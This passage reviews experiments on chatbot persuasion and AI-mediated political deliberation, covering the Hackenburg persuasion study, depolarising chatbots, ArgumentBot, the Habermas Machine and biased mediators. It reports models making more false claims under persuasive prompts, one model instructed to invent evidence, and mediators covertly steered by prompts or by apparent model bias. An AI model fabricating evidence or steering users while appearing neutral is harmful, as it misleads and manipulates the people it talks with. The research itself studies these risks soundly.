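A much larger study did find a winner. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025, report three experiments in the United Kingdom with 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). Nineteen models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants marked their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their average with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chance gave each model one of eight prompts:

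| Strategy | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, reflect the answers back and validate feelings, then bring in evidence |
| Storytelling | Tell a short, emotional story about another person and connect it to the issue |
| Norms | Show that other people in the user's community agree |
| Moral reframing | Find out what the user values and present the position as serving those values |
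| Debate | Combine rhetorical devices from parliamentary debates and rebut objections |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of the above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27 per cent more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal details about the user added less than half a point, which is consistent with the weak results for microtargeting in the American experiments.

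The result for deep canvassing is the most relevant to mediators, because the first half of that prompt describes much of what a cooperative mediator does. Human canvassers have used the technique to reduce prejudice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be weaker only when an AI uses it, for example because people find an AI less empathetic. Deep canvassing may also have done worse because it left less room for facts, since a model that uses three turns of a seven-turn chat to listen has four left for evidence.

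The researchers next counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Under the information prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (almost a perfect one), partly because the calculation uses averages for just eight prompts in each set of conversations. Persuasion rose by an estimated 0.30 points with each extra claim, and this estimate is more precise, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

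Even so, the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not the number of claims, and instructing a model to give facts may also make it write more or sound more confident. The pattern still held when they replaced the count with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

### More claims, and more false ones

If people respond to facts, it matters whether the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and they counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that measure, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

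Claims were less accurate where the models were more persuasive. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78 per cent of claims were accurate under the other prompts but only 62 per cent under the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, the share dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The researchers also examined the 500 conversations expected to be the most persuasive, based on their combination of model, prompt and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

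The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. The researchers told a version of the open model Llama to invent evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test of what lying can do, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions. Those with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

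Stafford accepts the by-product explanation and likens the models' behaviour to bullshit in the philosophical sense of speech that aims at an effect without regard to truth. He expects people to stop trusting models that keep misleading them. That may happen over the years, but a participant in a nine-minute chat can hardly check two dozen claims.

Under the elaboration likelihood model, presenting many facts can persuade people by the central route, if they weigh the facts, or by the peripheral route, if they take the number of facts as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. The whole result may reflect the peripheral route, in which case information persuades as a kind of manner. Researchers can't distinguish the two routes from opinion scores or counts of claims, but they could by asking people to rate deliberately weak arguments.

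The model links lasting change with the central route, so how long the effect lasts offers some indirect evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, and found that 36 per cent of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another. So people had not simply been humouring the chatbot, though more than half of the change had gone.

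### A chatbot that argues for the middle

A persuader with a more moderate goal is closer to what many people want from a mediator. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, told GPT-4o to move people to the midpoint of a seven-point scale and gave it fact-checked arguments for doing so. Whether the midpoint is a better position is a separate question. The first experiment, with 811 Americans, concerned support for Ukraine, and the midpoint was the current level of support. Half talked with this chatbot for up to six minutes. The rest talked with one instructed to validate their opinions and leave them more confident.

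People who talked with the depolarising chatbot ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the other group (d ≈ 0.42). Most participants in both groups didn't move at all. The effect was still detectable a month later in a follow-up survey, which Walter disguised as an unrelated study so people would be less likely to give the answers they thought the researcher wanted.

The comparison chatbot was not quite neutral because it built users' confidence, which could have pushed them towards more extreme views and made the other chatbot look better. There is little sign that this happened. The gap between liberals and conservatives who used the comparison chatbot stayed the same, while the gap among those who used the other chatbot shrank by 15 per cent.

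Participants' reactions to the two chatbots are good evidence for the information view. They enjoyed the validating chatbot more, trusted it more and felt that it dealt better with their concerns. But the depolarising chatbot told them more that they didn't already know, and it was the one that moved them. This shows that people can be more influenced by a chatbot they like less. It doesn't show that validation combined with arguments would fail, because the validating chatbot was instructed not to change anyone's mind.

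In the second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared three ways of delivering the same arguments, each with about 280 people. One group talked with the AI. Another talked with a human participant from the opposite side, who saw the list of arguments and would earn a one-dollar bonus for changing the other person's opinion. The third simply read the list. All three groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The list produced the largest shift and the human persuaders the smallest, but the differences could easily have arisen by chance. Participants enjoyed the AI conversation most, but it did not shift their opinions detectably more than the other two methods did.

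This experiment had no untreated group to show how much answers would have shifted anyway. As Walter reasoned about the first experiment, some people forget their earlier answer or tick a box carelessly, so answers shift a little even when opinions don't. Walter had screened out everyone who began at the midpoint, so random shifts would tend to move people towards it. Even the paid persuaders finished slightly closer to the middle than they started. Part of the movement in all three groups may therefore be noise. The experiment is better evidence that the formats performed alike than that any of them worked.

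Walter's analysis of why people moved is less clear. People who reported learning more moved further towards the middle, especially if they trusted the source, whereas enjoyment made no difference. But ten extra points on the 100-point learning scale were associated with only 0.024 scale points of movement, and in another of Walter's analyses, people who reported learning more finished further from the middle. In the AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with less movement, which seems to contradict the British finding that more claims persuade more. Walter suggests that the AI kept adding arguments with little new information. Another possible explanation is that people who resisted prompted the AI to give more arguments.

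### Why a conversation sometimes beats a page of text

Studies differ on whether talking with an AI persuades people more than reading does. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by the model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.94 points more (41 per cent). GPT-4.5's message moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation 3.60 points more (52 per cent). Neither Argyle and colleagues nor Walter found this advantage.

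Sample size partly explains why neither study found a clear advantage for conversation. If conversation were 41 per cent more effective than Argyle and colleagues' single messages, which had an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, the gain would be only 1 to 1.6 points, below the 2 points they had set out to detect. Walter's groups were smaller still, at about 280 people each, which gives a good chance of detecting a difference only if d is around 0.24 or more. But neither study's results consistently favoured conversation, and in Walter's the text did slightly better.

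The amount of content may explain more. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) recorded medians of 614 and 757 words from the chatbot in seven-turn chats like the British ones. If the British chatbots wrote as much, people who talked with them read three or four times as many words as those who got the 200-word message. In Walter's experiment, the people who read a list got more content, because the list had all ten arguments and the typical AI conversation covered only four. In the American experiments, where the main argument was much the same in every condition, the single messages and the direct conversation did about equally well.

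On this reading, the format that delivers more content tends to move people more, and conversation works mainly because it lets a chatbot say a lot before people lose interest. This fits all three studies, but none of them tested it. A fair comparison would give readers the full transcript of someone else's conversation, so they would see the same words without taking part.

The choice of issues may also matter. Most Americans have heard the arguments about immigration many times. The 707 British issues included council tax reform and social care funding, on which a chatbot has more to tell people and they have more to ask. That might also be why the effects in Britain were much larger. Among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot, the average conversation moved opinions by 15.2 points, several times the shift Argyle and colleagues found among people who mostly disagreed too.

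### A prompt for facts is still a strategy

People who think that strategy matters can reasonably reply that an instruction to supply facts is a dialogue strategy, so a 27 per cent gain from changing the prompt is an effect of strategy. So are the losses from moral reframing and deep canvassing. Supporters of the information view can accept this and argue that strategies work through the content they bring into a conversation or crowd out of it, but they can't also claim that the choice of instructions hardly matters.

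Perhaps manner affects how people argue and information affects what they conclude. In the experiment where GPT-4 answered people's social media posts, a respectful tone improved people's replies but did not change their attitudes. The same explanation would fit Hruschka and Appel's finding that receptive and unreceptive chatbots moderated opinions about equally.

A more serious problem for the information view is that its main result has not held up on newer models. Chen and colleagues tested the information prompt from the British study in two experiments with 19,145 participants, on the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. Overall, the prompt did no better than a plain instruction to persuade in either experiment. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side in the second experiment, from November 2025.

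| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The gains for Claude and Grok are small relative to the margins of error, but the loss for GPT is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information prompt in the first experiment (12.7 points against 17.1). The same prompt increased the effect by 27 per cent in the British study but cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half. So the wording of a prompt can matter even more than the British study suggested, but a designer can't assume that a strategy that works on one model will work on another.

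Lin and colleagues' study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in *Nature* in 2025, also supports the information view. The researchers found that chatbots persuaded less when barred from using facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case the drop in persuasion would not show that facts had made the chatbots persuasive.

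The researchers' own analysis of 4,790 conversations suggests that manner matters. A model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten strategies, and the researchers compared the ratings with how far the user's opinion had moved. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. Opinions moved more when the AI affirmed the user's concerns or treated the discussion as joint problem-solving, and less when it rebutted the user. The strongest link was with urging people to do something, such as sign a petition, which GPT-5 did unusually often under the plain prompt.

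These are only correlations, and the influence could run in the opposite direction. A chatbot may affirm people and suggest a petition because they are already changing their minds, and may rebut stubborn people who would have changed their views less anyway.

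## The case that AI mediators widen the arguments people consider

The persuasive chatbots argued for a side the researchers had chosen in advance. An AI mediator could use much the same ability to identify the arguments missing from a discussion and add them, whichever side they support. The idea draws on the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that collective decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens have reasoned them through together. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI could bring some of the benefits of well-run forums to far more people, provided it supports their reasoning and leaves the conclusions to them. People in such forums change their views in response to evidence and recognise concerns they had overlooked, but a citizens' assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members.

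Ruth and Dale at least hear each other's arguments. Suppose Ruth talks instead with three friends who all favour background checks. They don't insult each other, so a mediator that works on tone has nothing to improve, and they may know plenty of accurate facts. On the deliberative view, their conversation is still likely to go wrong.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes this as a striking regularity. People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. According to EBSCO's overview, James Stoner found in 1961 that people deciding in groups about risky behaviour shifted towards an extreme. Researchers first called this the "risky shift", but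 later work found the same tendency on questions that don't involve risk. Group polarisation refers to change within one group, though two opposing groups that each polarise will end up further apart.

Persuasive arguments theory attributes the shift to the arguments people hear. Suppose each of the four friends knows three arguments for checks, all different from the others', plus the one objection everybody has heard, that criminals don't fill in forms. Before they talk, each knows three arguments for checks and one against. Afterwards, each knows twelve for and one against. All four could judge every argument fairly and still come away more convinced, because most of the arguments they heard favored checks. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) explains that groups also tend to dwell on what everyone knows and neglect what only a few members know. If only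 one friend knows a good argument against checks, it may never come up.

According to social comparison theory, the shift comes from how people want to appear and owes little to the arguments themselves. Someone who mildly favours checks learns that the others favour them strongly and takes a stronger position, either to be liked or because so much agreement looks like evidence.

If a skewed pool of arguments causes the shift, an AI mediator can correct it by adding the missing ones. But if people are shifting to match their friends, they need a dissenter whose opinion matters to them, and a chatbot may not have that standing. It might need only a little, because in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people often went along with a unanimous and plainly wrong majority, but did so far less when even one other person dissented.

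### A bot that asks "Have you considered...?"

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi tested the first remedy with ArgumentBot, the informing bot described in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. They began by asking 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society across Europe about using AI in healthcare, then listed the distinct arguments in their answers.

Two, five and eight minutes into a ten-minute group chat, a language model checks which arguments on this list people haven't mentioned and picks one at random. The bot posts it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a short explanation that the researchers wrote beforehand. It doesn't ask anyone to reply. In one chat, the bot brought up AI's ability to spot rare symptoms, and a participant took up the point, adding that an AI would have much larger databases to draw on.

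The bot picks at random from the arguments left on the list, without trying to balance the two sides. It corrects a lopsided discussion only because the neglected side has more arguments left.

The researchers ran two experiments in the United Kingdom, with 1,786 people in July 2024 and 2,611 in December 2024, nearly all in groups of five. Some groups had no bot. In others, a bot called Alex took part as either an ordinary participant or a moderator, and the second experiment added versions that disclosed it was an AI. The main outcome was the number of different arguments each person mentioned, not counting the bot's own messages. The table shows the increase over groups without the bot, in standard deviations.

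| How the bot appeared | July 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alex (Moderator) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Alex | 0.16 | -0.01 (no detectable effect) |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 0.15 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 0.06 (no detectable effect) |

In both experiments, the bot did better as a moderator than as a participant, as long as nothing identified it as an AI. People may pay more attention to someone with an official role. But only the moderator's messages appeared in orange, so people may just have noticed them more.

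Disclosing that the moderator or participant was an AI made no detectable difference for either role. The estimate for the moderator was about a third lower with the AI label than without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance, though a modest penalty remains possible. When both roles were labelled as AI, the moderator no longer had a detectable advantage over the participant.

In the first experiment, groups without the bot raised an average of 14.7 different arguments and groups with it raised 16.2. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it. The bot posted three arguments per chat and the average gain was at most two, so people may mostly have repeated some of its suggestions. Vuk and colleagues could not tell whether people did this or the messages gave them new ideas. They also relied on GPT-4o to count the arguments, and two of the researchers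 agreed with it on 80 per cent of a sample of 100 comments.

Participants noticed new arguments but didn't think the discussion was more open to different viewpoints. In the second experiment, those with either kind of moderator rated the discussion as less representative, by 0.19 standard deviations, and people in all the bot conditions felt they had less opportunity to take part. The bot posted without regard to what people were discussing, which may have felt like an interruption in a chat that lasted only ten minutes. Its list also left out fringe opinions, so people who held them may have felt less represented.

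Vuk and colleagues chose healthcare because opinions on it are still fairly open, and they acknowledge that people with entrenched views may respond differently. Ruth's friends have heard about guns all their lives, so it might be harder to find an argument they haven't heard, and they might be quicker to dismiss it.

### Common ground in a one-sided group

A mediator that looks for agreement could make group polarisation worse. If three of four people oppose a policy, a fair summary of what the group shares will sound like opposition. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of mediator, "supportive AI", with "deliberative AI", which brings in missing points of view. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4.

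The deliberative AI draws on a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people on climate policy. The researchers sorted the responses into clusters and had a language model write a persona for each, covering its attitudes, motives and main arguments. During a discussion, the AI picks the persona most clearly missing, evaluates the conversation from that persona's standpoint, and searches a prepared set of documents for evidence on the points the persona would dispute. It then shows the group a card describing the persona and presents the counter-arguments. The supportive AI uses the same documents but summarises where the group agrees and still disagrees, and suggests a compromise.

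Sixteen master's students took part in four groups of four. Every group had one session with each AI, one about requiring homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance and the other about expanding wind power in the North Sea. Each session lasted 15 minutes, and the AI posted after every two and a half minutes of chat.

With the deliberative AI, fewer students moved in the direction their group initially leaned, and most groups' average positions became more moderate. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups became more extreme. The largest shift was in a group where three of the four members initially opposed the policy. Students also rated the deliberative AI higher than the supportive one for its effect on the arguments they heard (5.17 against 3.98) and, by a smaller margin, for its effect on social pressure (4.50 against 3.86). This fits the idea that an invented persona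 can supply an argument but gives people little support against social pressure.

Each group had four people, so one student moving one point on the scale changes the group's average by a quarter of a point. The researchers give no standardised effect sizes for polarisation and call their results descriptive, not conclusive. Every session included an AI, so the two groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway. The deliberative AI mostly kept people where they were, and the researchers found no clear difference in how many moved against their group's leaning.

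The experiment still points to a weakness in the case for cooperative mediators. It makes sense to look for shared concerns between Ruth and Dale, who start on opposite sides, but the same prompt could do harm among Ruth's friends. The summaries may add to the problem. According to research that Enríquez and colleagues cite, language models tend to underrepresent minority views when they summarise many contributions.

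### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's trained mediator, belongs to an earlier stage of this research. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published it in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. It handles groups of up to five people, who never talk to one another. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
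2. A generative model writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group shares.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election, and shows people the leading candidates.
5. People rank these themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
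6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. People rank those, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Because the system uses rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. If it added up how strongly each person liked each statement, someone could get their way by claiming to hate every statement except their favorite.

Both models began as copies of a language model that could only predict the next word. The designers then fine-tuned the reward model on participants' rankings and the generative model on highly rated statements. Several of them explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. They also explain that, because of this fine-tuning, their small, dated reward model did better than a large off-the-shelf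 model from 2024 or earlier. They note that one could also build such a machine from prompted chatbots, so its success is little evidence for or against dialogue strategies written as prompts.

More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that groups were also less divided after the mediation, and that sharing opinions alone did not have this effect. A group can become less divided by converging on an extreme, though, so this result doesn't rule out group polarisation. Better evidence for the deliberative view is that minority opinions influenced the statements. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the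 minority more weight than its numbers alone would.

Critics mostly object to calling this deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants never defend their views to each other or answer anyone's reasons. The process must also end in a statement of agreement, even if people's positions can't be reconciled. On his reading of Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but don't have to reach it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, Henrik Skaug Sætra criticizes the study for not measuring whether participants came to respect or understand each other. Another objection is that in step 3, as Revel and Pénigaud note in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them.

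Habermas also objected that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion, according to a newspaper report relayed in the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service.

Tessler and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that keeping people apart makes them franker but sacrifices trust and empathy. They also accept that the reward model's predictions may be wrong for people who express themselves less clearly, and one remedy they suggest is to let people see and correct those predictions. Finally, they say the original design deliberately focused on combining opinions fairly rather than on the quality of what people contributed. This last concession matters most for how people judge arguments, because participants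 saw each other's reasons only after the machine had merged them into a statement, and they rated the statement rather than the reasons.

Later designs restored discussion among participants. *Beyond Moderation* describes one called Dynamic Deliberation, in which people discuss an issue in rounds. Between rounds, an AI writes consensus statements for them to vote on and suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who started with the most extreme views.

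### Moderation without better arguments

All these systems give people text to read. An AI can also ask questions and let people supply the arguments themselves, as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues. José Ramón Enríquez tested this in *Beyond argumentation* (2025), with 5,000 participants in two experiments on deliberation.io, an open-source platform for public discussion that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab helps run. The AI talked with one person at a time and asked them to set out the arguments supporting their view. It introduced no outside information and did not act as a mediator or debate partner.

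In the first experiment, on gun restrictions based on mental health, people with extreme positions who talked with the Socratic AI became significantly more moderate compared with participants who wrote down their reflections alone or used an AI that either helped them manage their emotions or corrected their grammar. The second experiment compared the Socratic AI with the grammar corrector on abortion, handguns and voter identification. Participants with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

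Enríquez then analysed the transcripts and found that people had considered other perspectives more, but their arguments had not improved. A month later, the effects had only partly lasted.

This is a problem for the claim that dialogue improves reasoning. According to deliberative theory, people moderate because they exchange reasons, discover that some of their own are weak and find better ones. Here they moderated without an exchange or better arguments. It is also a problem for the information view, since the AI gave them no new facts. If moderation can happen this way, a more moderate opinion after a mediated discussion is poor evidence that anyone reasoned better.

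A defender of deliberation can reply that considering other perspectives is part of reasoning. Someone who remembers that rural gun owners may live an hour from the nearest police station is considering something she had ignored, even if the arguments she types are no better than before. She may already have had the missing arguments in memory. Edwards and Smith found that people search their memory for ways to refute an unwelcome argument, and a good question might prompt them to search for points they had overlooked instead.

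But the effects were concentrated among people who started with little confidence, had little contact with the other party and were easily swayed by cues from political leaders. The first two traits fit the defender's account, because people with those traits have more to gain from imagining another view. The third suggests that some of them might have taken the questions as a hint that their position was too extreme.

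A newer experiment offers some evidence that questions can improve what people say. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or federal funding for public broadcasting. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they thought, which parts they knew and which they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

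The researchers scored the discussions on an index that covers how well people justify their claims, how respectfully they treat others and whether they try to build consensus. Groups that had talked with the AI scored higher than the video groups (d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27). Their justifications were more sophisticated than the writing groups' (d = 0.27), but not detectably better than the video groups'. The higher overall scores may therefore reflect respect and consensus-building as much as better reasoning. Gemma 4 both generated the questions and scored the discussions, so its scores might be biased towards the kind of language its questions encourage. The researchers did check its scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages.

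Writing alone made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did (d = 0.14). People left to themselves may mostly rehearse their own side, which would explain this result and may be why an AI that keeps asking questions did better. But the AI didn't change opinions more overall. From start to finish, people in all three conditions moved by between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, though more of that change came before the discussion for those who had talked with the AI.

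The improvement in discussion quality came from groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38 compared with the video groups). The AI made no detectable difference in groups without opposing views, although there were only 88 of them. People who hold the deliberative view worry most about groups like these. Ruth and her friends, for example, could each spend seven minutes imagining Dale's reasons and then have much the same conversation as before.

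### Hearing an argument and weighing it

Even a mediator that reliably widened the range of arguments people consider might not improve their judgement. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable participants became more extreme on affirmative action after reading a balanced set of arguments. Persuasive arguments theory can't easily explain this, because the skew came from the readers rather than the arguments.

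ArgumentBot's main measure can't detect this, because it counts an argument as mentioned whether the writer calls it nonsense or finds it convincing. A bot would also score higher for introducing bad arguments if people repeated them.

An earlier paper, *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (Farag, Brand and colleagues, 2022), aimed to make people more understanding of opposing views without necessarily changing their own. It collected 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination, in which people playing the part of a chatbot drew on a bank of arguments. Understanding was measured by participants' attitudes to people who held the opposing views. In tests of automated systems, one built on arguments did about as well on this measure as one built on Wikipedia. But someone can think better of their opponents without thinking better of any particular argument, so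 this measure too leaves open whether dialogue strategies change how people judge arguments.

The most reasonable defence is that exposure to more arguments is necessary, even if it isn't enough. Ruth's friends can't weigh an argument that nobody mentions, and a mediator can mention it. This seems right, but it justifies less than the deliberative view usually claims. It also raises the problem of which arguments a mediator should include. If there were twelve good arguments for background checks and one against, a mediator that kept adding objections until the sides were even would leave people with a less accurate view than they started with.

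Shifts of opinion don't show whether people are judging arguments better, either. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, views tend to move in the same direction after a talk with a chatbot as in deliberative polls, but people can reach the same opinion by weighing arguments or by counting them. Introducing deliberately weak arguments would help to distinguish weighing from counting here too. If a weak argument that the group had missed moved opinion as much as a strong one, the mediator would have widened the discussion without improving how people judged the arguments in it.

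## The case that AI mediators steer people while seeming neutral

Whoever sets up a mediator decides which missing arguments it may add, whose worries it acknowledges and which claims it questions. Critics fear that these decisions push people towards one side, and that people don't notice because the mediator sounds fair. Suppose the owner of Ruth and Dale's forum favours background checks and uses the system prompt to tell the mediator to return to children's safety whenever the conversation stalls. Each of the mediator's messages could pass a rule against taking sides, but Dale would still spend the whole evening arguing about an issue that favours Ruth's side.

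Critics have to show both that a mediator moves people in a particular direction and that it seems neutral while doing so. Many of the experiments they rely on address only one of these claims.

### Setting the direction in the prompt

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested whether a prompt could shift opinions on US defence spending. They asked 336 Americans to mark their preference on an eight-point scale from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. Each person marked the scale again after at least six exchanges with a chatbot built on one of OpenAI's now-outdated GPT-4 models.

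The researchers instructed one chatbot to argue for a smaller budget, one to argue for a larger budget, and one to stay neutral. They wanted all three to stick to the same accurate facts. Both persuasive chatbots had to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. The first presented cuts as a way to lower the deficit, and the second presented defence as essential spending.

Support for spending fell by 0.44 points among people who talked with the pro-cuts chatbot, rose by 0.18 among those who talked with the pro-increase chatbot, and fell by 0.25 among those who talked with the neutral one. Only the pro-increase chatbot's effect differed detectably from the neutral chatbot's, by 0.43 points (a d of roughly 0.4).

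Wise and colleagues present this experiment as a test of whether framing alone can move people. But their prompts also told the two persuasive chatbots, and not the neutral one, to "persuasively convince" the user. The experiment therefore confirms that whoever writes a prompt can choose the direction in which a chatbot moves people. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same on a far larger scale, though accuracy fell under the most persuasive prompts. The Wise experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a choice of values, which is how a biased mediator would most likely work.

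The figures show little sign of the backfire effect that the researchers also report, in which people hardened their views when a chatbot appealed to values they didn't share. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the pro-cuts chatbot, 12 ended up wanting more spending, as did 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one. Among liberals, 11 per cent moved towards lower spending after talking with the pro-increase chatbot, against 13 per cent with the neutral one. There is more sign of persuasion, as 37 per cent of liberals moved towards higher spending after talking with the pro-increase chatbot, against 13 per cent with the neutral one.

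In another experiment, University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from ordinary ChatGPT or from a version with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its bias. According to Wise and colleagues, recognising the bias did little to protect people, so a chatbot may be able to steer people without seeming neutral.

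A designer can also set a chatbot's position relative to the user's. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each discussed the question with a chatbot that always opposed them, always supported them, or offered one argument for each side. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model. Each student then discussed the same question by text with a research assistant, who followed a script, disagreed at first and gradually worked towards a consensus.

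| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance after the chatbot | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | Exchanges with the assistant in which students expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% | 5.49 | 39% |
| Opposing | 59% | 4.56 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 33% | 5.17 | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed the most opinions but earned the least trust, so a company that judged its chatbots by how much users liked them would probably drop it. The evidence that it changed more opinions is weak, however, because its lead over the balanced chatbot was barely statistically significant and its lead over the reinforcing one was not significant. A third of the students changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them, which suggests that many were undecided.

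The students' comments about the research assistant bear more directly on how people judge arguments. Of the students who liked the assistant, most who had faced the opposing chatbot praised the assistant's reasoning, while most of the others praised friendliness or patience. The assistant had used the same set of arguments with everyone. A chatbot might therefore influence what people notice in the next argument they hear, even if it doesn't push them towards a side. But the comments come from a few dozen students, and the researchers didn't ask them to rate individual arguments.

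Defenders of mediators can point out that an opposing chatbot doesn't pretend to be neutral, and the students responded by trusting it less. They can also argue that a prompt is easier to inspect than a human mediator's sympathies. A forum could publish its prompt, and outsiders could run the mediator on the same quarrel with the sides swapped to see whether it treated them differently. This is a good reply to the worry about a forum owner's hidden line, but it doesn't help if the bias comes from the model, because the published prompt could still be fair.

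### A chatbot with no assigned side

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of bias in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Some then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. For each conversation, the researchers either prompted the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, prompted it to maintain the opposite, or gave it no position. They never instructed it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views aloud without talking to an AI.

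Compared with the control group, people who talked with the chatbot that had no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". That was nearly two-fifths of the 0.96-point shift produced by the chatbot told to defend that position. The chatbot told to defend "too far" moved people only 0.38 points in the other direction. The chatbot with no assigned position had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed with the direction of the shift, but they also had the most room to move.

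GPT-4o also argued differently depending on which position it was assigned. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the transcripts, and its labels matched human coding about 92 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o defended "not far enough", it introduced new evidence in 98 per cent of conversations and usually engaged with people's reasons, whether or not they agreed with it. When it defended "too far", it hedged more and changed the subject more often. It engaged with the reasons of 92 per cent of the people who shared that view but only 25 per cent of those who opposed it. People rated the two chatbots as similarly persuasive, although one had moved opinions more than twice as far as the other.

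This result should worry anyone who plans to check a mediator by asking users how much it influenced them. It doesn't quite establish that the chatbot seemed neutral, because participants rated its persuasiveness and how closely it aligned with them, not its fairness.

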